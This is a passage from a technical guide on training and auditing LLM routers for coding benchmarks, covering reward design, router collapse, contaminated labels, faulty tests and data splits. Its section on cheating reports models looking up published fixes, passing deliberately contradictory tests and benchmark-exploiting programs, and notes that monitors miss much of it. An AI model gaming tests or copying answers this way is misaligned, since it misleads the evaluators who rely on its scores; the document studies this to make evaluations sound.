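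A router that does no better than chance would not be unusual. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) describes a two-model router designed to avoid several faults of commercial routers, but the router's results were within noise of random routing.

### Comparing rewards on the toy matrix

In the toy outcome matrix, which policy looks best depends on the choice of reward. The table gives each policy's total reward over the six tasks. "Router" is the example router that solved four tasks for $3.90. No model solves task 6, so all three tie there, and Small gets the label because it is the cheapest.

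| Reward | Always Small | Always Medium | Always Large | Router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary imitation of the oracle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Partial credit for ties | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected utility, λ = 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Success × (1 − 0.5 × cost) | 1.90 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 4.00 |
| Minus cost, failures free | −0.60 | −2.40 | −6.00 | −3.90 | −2.10 |
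| Minus cost, $4 charge per failure | −16.60 | −14.40 | −14.00 | −11.90 | −6.10 |

Under binary imitation, always choosing Small earns the same reward as the router, although it solves only two tasks. Under partial credit, always choosing Large earns the same reward as the router, although it costs $2.10 more for the same number of solved tasks. Training on either reward therefore does not favor the router. If failures carry no penalty, always choosing Small beats even the oracle, because the oracle spends money on solving tasks.

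Maximising expected utility leads to the same choices as minimising cost plus a fixed charge for each failed task. The charge is (1 − λ)/λ times the most expensive model's price. That price is $1.00 here, so λ = 0.3 means a charge of $2.33 and λ = 0.2 means $4.

A charge in dollars is easier to set, because a builder can estimate what a failure costs in developers' time or repeat attempts. On these six tasks, the best single model is Small if the charge is below $1.80, Medium if it is between $1.80 and $3.60, and Large if it is higher. The router beats all three once the charge exceeds $1.65. TwinRouterBench, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a flat charge like this on its live leaderboard.

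Qian and colleagues' version of the reward that multiplies by success gives every failure zero, so failing task 6 after spending a dollar is no worse than failing it after spending ten cents. The weight on cost, λ, is also hard to tune. On LiveCodeBench, raising λ from 1 to 2 improved accuracy and lowered the cost, but raising it to 3 cut accuracy from 67.7% to 42.3% while saving only 10% more. Even with a reward that penalized waste, Qian and colleagues report that their router settled into "disappointingly simple patterns", without the multi-step strategies they had hoped for.

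Another option is to let price matter only when models are equally good. Lai and colleagues trained a router to rank a better model above a worse one, and the cheaper model first when quality was equal. On RouterBench, it matched the strongest model's score at 89% of that model's cost. Two simpler routers that included cost in their training objective did not reach the strongest model's score on any of four benchmarks. But most of the gain came from other parts of the design, since removing the tie-breaking rule raised the cost of matching the strongest model by at most 1.5 percentage points on any benchmark.

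All of these rewards depend on correct grades, so a faulty test that rejects a good patch trains the router to avoid the model that wrote the patch.

### How the training method can lock in a collapse

Becker and Garg trained their router with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several choices for the same task and compares their rewards. The formula, as Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, give it, is

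advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight samples for a task pick the same model, and that model's reward is fixed, every advantage is zero and the router learns nothing from the task. A collapsed router therefore gets almost no signal that another model would have done better.

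One remedy is to reward variety. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the router spreads its choices, to stop it from always choosing the largest model. Yu and colleagues give a bonus for choosing models that the router has used less often, but only when the answer is good enough. Both methods keep the router trying other models, which it must do to learn when they help. But random choices also produce variety, and an even split may be wrong. In the Applied Compute data, the oracle chose Nemotron about three quarters of the time.

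Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo a carefully chosen penalty for failure. In the toy matrix with λ = 0.3, suppose half the samples for each task choose Small and half choose Medium. On task 1 both models succeed, so Small gets a reward of 0.67 and Medium gets 0.58. On task 2 Small fails and gets −0.03, while Medium again gets 0.58. The gap between the two rewards is almost seven times as large on task 2, but after the division the advantages are +1 and −1 on both tasks, so saving 30 cents on task 1 counts as much as solving task 2.

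Yu and colleagues partly reverse this effect by giving more weight to tasks whose sampled rewards vary widely. A builder can also leave out the division.

### How to detect a collapse

The simplest check is to count how many tasks go to each model. *OrcaRouter* (2026) reports that its router used all ten models in the pool and sent about 32% of queries to the most-used one. A version without access to the queries sent everything to one model.

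A router can vary its choices overall and still send every query of one kind to the same model. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested a router that sent all coding and mathematics queries to the strongest model, even when simpler models would have been enough. Its choices look varied on a mixed benchmark, but a team that uses it only for code gets the same model every time. The share of queries sent to each model should therefore be counted separately for each kind of task, and for easy and hard tasks. Lu and colleagues found that these shares barely changed between hard queries and the full set, which suggests that the routers mostly favoured models that were strong overall.

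A fallback setting can also produce a constant policy, even when nothing went wrong in training. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) evaluated Aurelio, an open-source router that used its default mid-priced model for all but a handful of tasks. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the mid-priced model happened to score slightly higher than the strong one (81.0% against 79.7%), so Aurelio shared that small advantage without making a useful routing decision.

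Cohen's kappa measures how often the router agrees with the oracle beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected if the router sent the same share of tasks to each model but chose the tasks at random. In the toy matrix, the router agrees with the oracle on three of six tasks, and chance agreement is 28%, so kappa (κ) is 0.31. Always choosing Small also agrees on three tasks and earns the same binary reward, but its chance agreement is 50%, so its κ is 0.

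Kappa is strict when several models can solve a task, because it gives no credit for choosing a different model that works. For this reason, Becker and Garg put more weight on total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all models, of the absolute difference between the share of tasks the router sends to a model and the share the oracle sends to it. But this distance ignores which tasks each model gets, so a router that shuffled the oracle's choices among the tasks would have a distance of zero, even if it ignored every task description.

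Shuffling the router's choices across tasks gives a better test. Each model keeps the same share of tasks, so any drop in the number solved shows how much the router gained by matching models to tasks. In the toy matrix, the router solves 4 tasks, while a random shuffle of its choices solves 3.33 on average. Real costs vary by task, so the builder should also compare the total bill, including the charge for failures.

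The last comparison is between the router and each model used on its own, with the same penalty for failures. Sometimes the best single model wins because the task descriptions contain too little information for a router to improve on it. Retraining the router on shuffled labels, as Garg and Sagtani did, helps to identify such cases. If the router trained on real labels does no better than the one trained on shuffled labels, even under a reward that penalizes failure properly, the builder can use the best single model and save the cost of running a router.

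## Checking the labels for leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating

Even with a well-chosen reward, training produces a bad router if the outcome matrix is wrong. Each cell records only whether a model passed a task, and a model can pass for reasons that will not recur on new tasks. It may have memorised the published fix, guessed an unstated detail that a faulty test requires, or tampered with the grading. The router then learns to prefer that model for tasks that look similar.

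This last step is an inference, since no published study seems to have trained a coding router on both contaminated and clean labels and compared the results. The nearest evidence comes from knowledge questions, where Garg and Sagtani put the opportunity cost at 13 to 17 percentage points. They argue that labels based on exact answers, instead of a language model's verdicts, would recover part of it. Lu and colleagues found that routers tend to favour whichever model is strongest overall, so a model with an inflated score may also attract extra tasks of every kind.

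### A pool in which one model has memorised ten tasks

Suppose a pool has two models and a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which concern web forms. Without memorised fixes, model A would solve 60 tasks and model B 70, with B doing better on both the form tasks and the rest. But A has memorised the fixes for ten of the form tasks. It would have solved four of those anyway, so memorisation adds six passes. B fails four of those six tasks.

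| Tasks solved | With A's memorised fixes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, all 100 tasks | 66 | 60 |
| Model B, all 100 tasks | 70 | 70 |
| Oracle | 78 | 74 |
| Oracle gap | 8 | 4 |
| Model A, 20 form tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Model B, 20 form tasks | 12 | 12 |
| Router: form tasks to A, the rest to B | 72 | 66 |

A's score is six points too high, and the oracle gap has doubled. A router that picks the better model for each kind of task now sends all 20 form tasks to A, though with clean labels it would send A none of the 100 tasks. The router appears to beat B by two points, but on new tasks of the same mix, which A has not memorised, it would solve about 66%, four points less than B alone. Testing on a random held-out portion of the 100 tasks would not reveal this, because that portion would also contain memorised tasks.

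How much memory it takes to mislead the router depends on how concentrated it is. If A would honestly solve a share p of some category and has memorised a random share s of it, its measured success rate is

p + s(1 − p)

A overtakes a better model with success rate q once s exceeds (q − p)/(1 − p). For the form tasks that threshold is one third, so seven memorised tasks out of 20 would be enough. If the ten memorised tasks were spread evenly over the whole benchmark, A's score would still rise by about four points, but B would stay ahead on both kinds of task, so the router would keep choosing B.

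Memory that every candidate shares also does less harm to routing. It raises all the scores without changing which model looks best.

The effect of a faulty test depends on the fault. A test that rejects every solution doesn't show which model is better. An overly strict test favours models that made the same choices as the original developer. A lenient test passes a cheap model's incomplete fix, so a router trained to find the cheapest success sends similar tasks to that model.

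### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

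The 82 defective tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the full count may be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still documents its method for running it.

OpenAI also checked whether models had memorized the tasks. For each task, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much task-specific detail their answers contained. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly when given a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID.

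Memory matters most where the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's later releases. A capable model that works from the description fails such a test unless it remembers the fix.

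Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 5.6-point oracle gap in Becker and Garg's matrix. Their pool included Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-5.2. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the Opus 4.7 release notes, in which Anthropic says its memorisation screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified. It is unknown how many of Opus's wins in the matrix depend on memory. OpenAI gave examples of recall but no count for each model, so its audit can't show which candidates gained most.

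### SWE-bench Pro and its critics

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented it as resistant to contamination, with code that models had not seen. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track Pro as a clearer signal than Verified. OpenAI's probes partly supported this view, since recall was much rarer on Pro and no model reproduced a complete fix.

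In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher made the final judgment and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Groups of five engineers per task classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

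Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests account for some of these passes. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Memory and lucky guesses may account for the rest.

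Other auditors had found problems earlier, though they disagreed about which kind was most common. The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) reported on 100 randomly chosen tasks and highlighted tests that barely checked the requested feature. In May, the start-up Datacurve reviewed runs on 30 random tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of those runs, more often by rejecting correct patches (24%) than by accepting wrong ones (8.5%). Datacurve used a language model as judge and was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

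The choice of benchmark can change which model looks best. In June the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, and after the switch it overtook Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. A router trained on the Pro results would probably have learned to avoid GPT-5.5. Cheap models' scores can change even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39% of Pro and nothing on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's reference solutions are more than five times as long, so difficulty may explain much of the drop.

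Some also questioned OpenAI's motives. Sina's *双标?!* ("Double standard?!", 2026) reports the complaint that the company rejected Pro just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, had overtaken it. The timing does not weaken the finding much, because critics with no stake in that contest had described the same faults months earlier.

A better defence of SWE-bench Verified comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists the benchmark as not yet saturated and publishes the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks. The lab fitted a model with one ability score per system and one difficulty score per task. On results left out of the fitting, the model rated a randomly chosen pass as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. The grades are therefore far from random, and the benchmark can still separate strong systems from weak ones. But a router also has to identify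 the tasks that are exceptions to the overall ranking, and memorised answers and faulty tests distort the results most on those tasks.

### Cheating by candidate models

Some passes come from models that found the answer instead of working it out, or that interfered with the grading. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that scored at or near 100% on six benchmarks for AI agents without solving any tasks. The researchers built the program to exploit the benchmarks, so its scores show that such cheating is possible but not how often ordinary models do it.

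*ImpossibleBench* measures how often models cheat. It changes the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, so that only a model that cheats can pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on SWE-bench but 2.9% of a similar set based on LiveCodeBench. The models date from 2025 and had access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero. That is reassuring about labels from the standard SWE-bench set-up, which keeps the tests hidden.

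Hidden tests do not stop a model from looking up the published fix. Datacurve's reviewers concluded that two Claude models had done so in more than 12% of their runs on SWE-bench Pro. The rate was about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. These figures are rough because the reviewers checked only about 90 runs per model, but the difference between model families is large. Copied fixes made up about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in the sample, so a router trained on such labels would overestimate how well Opus does on tasks with no published fix to find.

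Benchmark operators have begun to check for cheating. The Terminal-Bench team now requires a full record of every passing run. An AI judge reviews the records, and a run scores zero if the agent cheated. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a similar review, and the firm publishes the share of each agent's attempts that had a pass revoked.

### Which benchmarks evaluators use now

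OpenAI has not named a replacement for Pro, but it asks for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis (2026) currently bases the coding part of its main index on two benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 (weighted 15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (weighted 10%). It lists LiveCodeBench, which several router studies use, among its legacy evaluations.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 132 tasks, each requiring a patch good enough for a project's maintainer to accept. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The tasks are private, which limits contamination but also prevents a router's builder from inspecting the tests or training on them. Cognition sells a coding agent, which gives it a stake in the results, but independent runs by Artificial Analysis provide some check on them. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, publishes its tasks and solutions.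 Its newest version, 4.1, keeps the same 66 tasks but corrects graders that had rejected valid solutions.

Builders who need hundreds of public tasks with recorded results will therefore probably keep training routers on SWE-bench Verified or Pro. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task verdicts for either audit, so builders can't just delete the broken tasks and have to do their own audit.

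### How to audit an outcome matrix

#### Probe every candidate for memorised tasks

A simple version of OpenAI's probe is to show a model part of a bug report and ask for the rest of the report, the file that changed and the fix. Another model can then compare the reply with the original. Repeating the probe on tasks too recent to be in the training data shows how often a good guess is mistaken for memorisation. Every model in the pool needs the same probe, because removing only the tasks A memorised would bias the matrix towards B.

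Exact recall is good evidence that a model saw the task in training, but a lack of recall does not rule it out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that advanced reasoning models can train extensively on benchmark questions with worked reasoning while existing detectors find almost no trace of it. OpenAI excluded reasoning models from its probes.

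#### Compare scores before and after the training cutoffs

A model cannot have memorised a bug fix written after its training cutoff, so a lower score on newer tasks may mean that it memorised some of the older fixes. Newer tasks may also be harder, so model A's drop in score minus model B's is more useful than either drop alone. Tasks dated between the two models' cutoffs are left out of both the older and newer groups.

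In the example, A's score on form tasks would fall from 70% to 40% while B's stayed at 60%, so A's drop would be 30 points more than B's. With only 20 tasks on each side of the cutoffs, the standard error of that difference would be about 22 points if the results were independent, so even contamination this severe could be mistaken for chance. With 100 tasks on each side, the standard error would be about 10 points.

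SWE-bench Verified cannot supply the newer tasks because it draws on a dataset from 2023, so the builder has to collect recent fixes from the same projects. If there are too few, the builder can compare tasks by their similarity to public training data, which is a weaker check. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the most and least familiar tasks in two older coding benchmarks. Familiar tasks may also be easier, so such a gap does not prove memorisation.

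#### Audit the tests where models disagree

Rows where the models get different results influence a router most, so the audit should start there. There may be many of these rows, since models in the three pools tested in *LLM Router* (2026) disagreed on 35%, 62% and 86% of questions. Bug-fixing matrices are more manageable. In Becker and Garg's, Opus fell short of the oracle on at most about 85 tasks, few enough for an engineer to read them all.

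The tasks to read first are the ones a weak model passes and stronger models fail. The Stanford results can help find them, because they show whether most of the better systems also failed.

Models may disagree on a task by luck, so the builder should run each one on it several more times before reading the task. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) found that drawing new single answers to the same question changed which model scored best for 64.5% of questions on a mathematics benchmark and 97% on a science benchmark. Coding agents may be steadier, but a label from one run is still weak evidence.

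If the disagreement persists, a reviewer should read the description, the tests and the original fix, looking for ways that a correct patch could fail or an incomplete one could pass. AI agents can do the first review, but in OpenAI's Pro audit they reported fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, with the largest difference on lenient tests.

The audit also needs a sample of the rows where the models agree. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) used a language model to relabel 360 quick decisions of the kind that agents make. The new labels matched the originals on 90% of the cases that both tested models got right, 76% of those where they disagreed, and only 13% of those that both got wrong. Many of the disputed labels depended on how strictly the relabeling model interpreted the question, so this does not prove that 87% were wrong, but it suggests that unanimous failures often point to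 a bad label. If the router learns to pick the cheapest model that passes, rows where every model passes need checking too, because a lenient test can pass wrong answers and teach the router to choose the cheapest model.

#### Read a sample of passing runs

Only passing runs matter here, because a failed attempt to cheat does not change a label. Models cheat at different rates, so each one needs its own sample of passing runs. If 5% of a model's passes involved cheating, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 79% of the time, and a sample of 59 would include one 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, finding none in n runs means the true rate is probably below 3/n.

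Automated monitors can check every run, but they miss many cases of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. People should therefore read some of the runs that the monitor cleared.

#### Remove or relabel the bad rows and retrain

If a test is wrong, the builder can correct it and regrade every model's saved patch. If a model cheated, the builder can rerun the task with the answer out of the model's reach. Epoch AI, for example, blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the fix. Terminal-Bench instead scores the cheating run as zero. That makes sense on a leaderboard, but for a router it may replace one wrong label with another, because the model might have solved the task without cheating.

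Memorised tasks can't be repaired in this way, because the model has already learned the fix. It is safest to remove the row for every model, so that all the scores still cover the same tasks. In the example, removing the ten memorised rows leaves ten form tasks. If B had solved six of the ten removed tasks, A now has four passes and B has six, and the retrained router goes back to choosing B. If the probe had found only five memorised tasks, and B had solved three of those, the models would tie at nine passes out of 15, so a partial clean-up can remove A's false lead without restoring B's real one.

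The builder should set the rules for removing rows before looking at the router's new score, and apply them to both training and test tasks. Otherwise the builder could choose removals that improve the score. Ganhotra argues that any published score should come with the audit's findings and a second score on the cleaner subset. For a router, the share of tasks sent to each model before and after retraining is just as informative. If A's share falls sharply once the suspect rows are removed, the router's preference for A came from those rows.

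## Splitting tasks by repository, time and source

Even with correct labels, a held-out score is too high if the test tasks resemble the training tasks more closely than future tasks will. Two bug reports from the same project share file names, vocabulary and often code, so a router trained on one can do well on the other by matching these details.

How strict the split should be depends on where the router will be used. A company that wants a router only for its own three repositories can fairly test it on later tasks from those repositories, because any rule the router learned about project names will still work there. Testing a claim about coding tasks in general requires projects the router wasn't trained on.

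### A random split of SWE-bench Verified

The most common split assigns tasks to the training and test sets at random. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from each of the 12 projects. The last two columns show how many of each project's tasks a random 80/20 split puts in each set on average.

| Project | Tasks | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 184.8 | 46.2 |
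| SymPy | 75 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 35.2 | 8.8 |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| Astropy | 22 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| xarray | 22 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| pytest | 19 | 15.2 | 3.8 |
| Pylint | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Requests | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| seaborn | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Flask | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

This split stops the router from looking up a test task's own result and leaves 400 tasks for training. But almost every test task comes from a project the router has trained on. The only likely exceptions are the single Flask task and the two seaborn tasks.

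Suppose a cheap model solves 75% of the Django tasks and 45% of the others, while an expensive model solves 80% and 70%. A router that cannot distinguish easy tasks from hard ones can still learn to send Django tasks to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one. It would solve 72.3% of the benchmark, against 74.6% for the expensive model alone, while sending 46% of the tasks to the cheap model. It would score about the same on a random test set, because the rule holds for the benchmark's 12 projects.

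A company whose code never mentions Django saves nothing, because every task goes to the expensive model. On a company's own Django code, the rule may be wrong.

A builder can check whether a router's choices depend only on which project a task comes from by fitting a second router on the project's name alone. If the full router does no better than the second on the random test set, there is no evidence that it can predict difficulty within a project. Deleting the name from the bug report is not enough to prevent this, because file paths and function names also identify the project.

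A similar problem arises when a test mixes several datasets. Li and colleagues found that good routers score close to a policy that is given only the dataset each question comes from. They suggest that much of the gain from routing may reflect coarse differences between datasets.

Some splits are even weaker. Stanford AIMS Lab built a matrix of which systems solved which tasks, then held out 20% of its cells instead of 20% of the tasks. When its model predicts a held-out result, it has usually seen about 107 other systems' results on the same task. This is a reasonable way to check difficulty estimates, but a router has no such results for a new task.

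### Holding out whole repositories

A repository split puts all of a project's tasks in either the training set or the test set, so the router cannot gain from project names or shared code. Candidate models may still have memorised the fixes, and related projects can still leak information between the sets. Seaborn builds on Matplotlib, for example, so the two belong in the same set.

Django has so many of the tasks that holding it out for testing leaves only 269 for training. Holding out Sphinx, Matplotlib and xarray instead gives a test set of 100 tasks, but it covers only three projects, and Django then makes up 58% of the training set.

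The number of projects matters because tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent tasks that a clustered sample is worth:

effective tasks = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two tasks from the same project in the quantity being compared, such as the router's lead over a fixed model. For projects of unequal size, m is the sum of the squared project sizes divided by N, which is 129 for SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks give as much information as about 219 independent tasks if ρ is 0.01, and about 67 if ρ is 0.05.

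*LLM Router* shows that splitting data by group can change which router looks best. Six routers were trained on science and mathematics questions and tested on questions from the humanities and social sciences. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than when they were trained on a mix of all subjects. GraphRouter, the best of the six after mixed training, fell from 91.3% to 85.6% and into fourth place, while nearest-neighbour voting lost only 0.4 points. The mixed training set also differed in other ways, so the change of subject may not explain the whole loss.

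A builder who cannot hold out all of Django can split it by class inheritance. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) made 3,539 tasks from individual Django methods. They kept classes related by inheritance on the same side of the split, which gave 3,180 training tasks and 359 test tasks. This prevents closely related code from appearing on both sides, but a router can still learn what is typical of Django.

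### Testing on later tasks

A date split puts older tasks in the training set and newer ones in the test set, as in real use. If the test tasks are also newer than the training cutoff of every candidate model, no candidate can have memorised their fixes. The relevant date is the day the fix, or a discussion that gives it away, became public. New Django issues still mention Django, so a date split alone does not stop a router from relying on project names.

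SWE-bench Verified allows only part of this test. Half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*), so a builder could train a router on the older half and test it on the newer half to see whether its rules still work on later issues. But neither half is recent enough to test for memorisation.

NS and colleagues ran four models on 100 Python bugs from 2026 and compared the success rates with the models' public results on SWE-bench Multilingual.

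| Model | Public tasks | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 ranked last on the public benchmark but first on the fresh tasks. The tasks' age may not be the main cause of this change, because the public benchmark contains no Python and each model's rate on the fresh tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points. Even so, a router that estimated model quality from the public results would have started with a doubtful ranking.

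Date splits are expensive to maintain. The builder has to run every model on the new tasks, and the test set becomes outdated as newer models join the pool, because their training data may include those tasks. Shibaev and colleagues used 341 LiveCodeBench problems added after October 1, 2024, but many current models were trained on data from well after that date.

### Holding out a whole benchmark

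Training on one benchmark and testing on another also prevents a router from relying on the first benchmark's wording, task selection or grading. This requires a second outcome matrix and works only if the two benchmarks are separate, but many share tasks or projects.

SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are the simplest case of benchmarks that can overlap. *UTBoost* (2025) describes them as subsets of 300 and 500 tasks from the same set of 2,294. Two random subsets of those sizes would share about 65 tasks.

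Other benchmarks use the same code for different tasks. *TestGenEval* (2024) tests how well models write tests for 11 projects, all of which are also in SWE-bench Verified. Django supplies 451 of TestGenEval's roughly 1,200 tasks. *FEA-Bench* (2025) tests how well models add new features, and at least ten of its projects come from SWE-bench. A router trained on SWE-bench Verified would face a new kind of task on either benchmark, but its training data would already include every project in TestGenEval and some of those in FEA-Bench.

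### Finding near-duplicates

Any of these splits can put one version of a task in the training set and another in the test set. The most reliable way to find such pairs is to compare identifiers. Bug fixes can be matched by repository, pull request number and starting commit. Several benchmarks may collect contest problems from the same sites, so these can be matched by site and problem number.

Lee used 98 questions, each in three languages, for a total of 294. After a random 80/20 split, about 96% of the test questions would have at least one translation in the training set. Comparing words would miss most of these pairs, but matching question IDs would find them all.

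When identifiers differ, a text match can find copied descriptions. The builder should first remove standard text such as issue templates, which makes unrelated reports look alike, and then break each description into overlapping runs of, say, eight words. The similarity of two descriptions is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both.

Embeddings can also find reworded copies. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. No threshold suits every embedding model, and reports from one project may all look fairly similar, so the builder should read the pairs from most to least similar and set the threshold where true duplicates become rare.

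Two reports can also describe the same fault in such different terms that neither method connects them. If their reference fixes come from the same commit or change the same function, the tasks probably belong together. The builder then links all the matching pairs into groups and keeps each group on one side of the split. If task A matches B and B matches C, all three stay together even if A and C look unrelated.

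#### RouteLLM's check, and later practice

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) ran an early check of this kind in *RouteLLM*. They trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, using about 65,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Before testing on three public benchmarks, they searched the training data for prompts similar to each test question and discarded any question with a match at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95.

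The check removes near-copies but leaves in questions of the same type, and training on those can help a router a lot. Four routers trained only on Arena data scored 0.47 to 0.52 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where random routing scores 0.50. When Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 questions from MMLU's validation set, less than 2% of the training data, the scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.60.

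Adding such questions is a sensible way to adapt a router to known work, and Ong and colleagues recommend it. For unfamiliar work, the scores from Arena data alone are a better guide. Ong and colleagues also measured how close each benchmark was to the training data. They found each test question's highest similarity to any training prompt, then averaged the results. For MMLU, the added questions raised this average from 0.48 to 0.57. Any builder can report the same measure beside a held-out score.

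The models in that study are now outdated, but later routers are not always tested on a stricter split. *VDAR-Router* (2026) describes a router that looks up the 30 most similar past queries. Its tests on two routing benchmarks use an 80/20 split, with both sides drawn from the same distribution. This favours lookup, because most test queries are likely to have close matches among the past queries.

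### How three coding studies split their tasks

Recent studies of coding routers use anything from a strict repository split to no split at all. The timeout cascade in the last row is from *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Unit of split | Test tasks | Tuned on test tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, artificial bugs | Repository | About 170 with results from both models | Threshold: no |
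| Son and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Task, in five folds | 100 | Threshold: no |
| NS and colleagues | Repository | 266, from three projects | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | 466 | Timeout: yes |

Son and colleagues do not state whether they kept each project's tasks in the same fold when they divided SWE-bench Verified into five folds. They must have split at least Django, because it has 231 tasks and each fold has only 100. During training they replaced each bug report with a paraphrase, which makes the wording harder to memorise but does not hide which project the report concerns.

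Son and colleagues got very different results on their two test sets. Their score measures the whole trade-off between cost and solved tasks, and a score of 1 means the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model, their router scored up to 0.780 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.627 for a version that saw only the bug report. On artificial bugs from unseen repositories, the router scored 0.571 and the report-only version 0.555. With GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, the router scored at most 0.547 on the unseen repositories, below the report-only version's 0.626.

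Son and colleagues attribute the weak results to differences between the repositories in each split. Shared projects may have helped on SWE-bench Verified, but the comparison cannot prove it, because artificial and real bugs also differ in other ways.

The 0.780 is the best test score among four settings for how many turns the cheap model takes before the decision. The three-turn setting did best on the validation tasks, but it scored 0.750 on the test tasks. Choosing it would have reduced the lead from 15.3 points to 12.3.

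NS and colleagues used the strictest split of the three. They excluded 23 repositories from all training and calibration data, which covered every project in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They fitted the router and set its threshold on about 100 fresh tasks, then froze both before running the benchmark. Even so, the candidate models may have seen the test projects in training, and NS and colleagues describe the diversity of their test as "closer to three codebases than to 266 independent draws".

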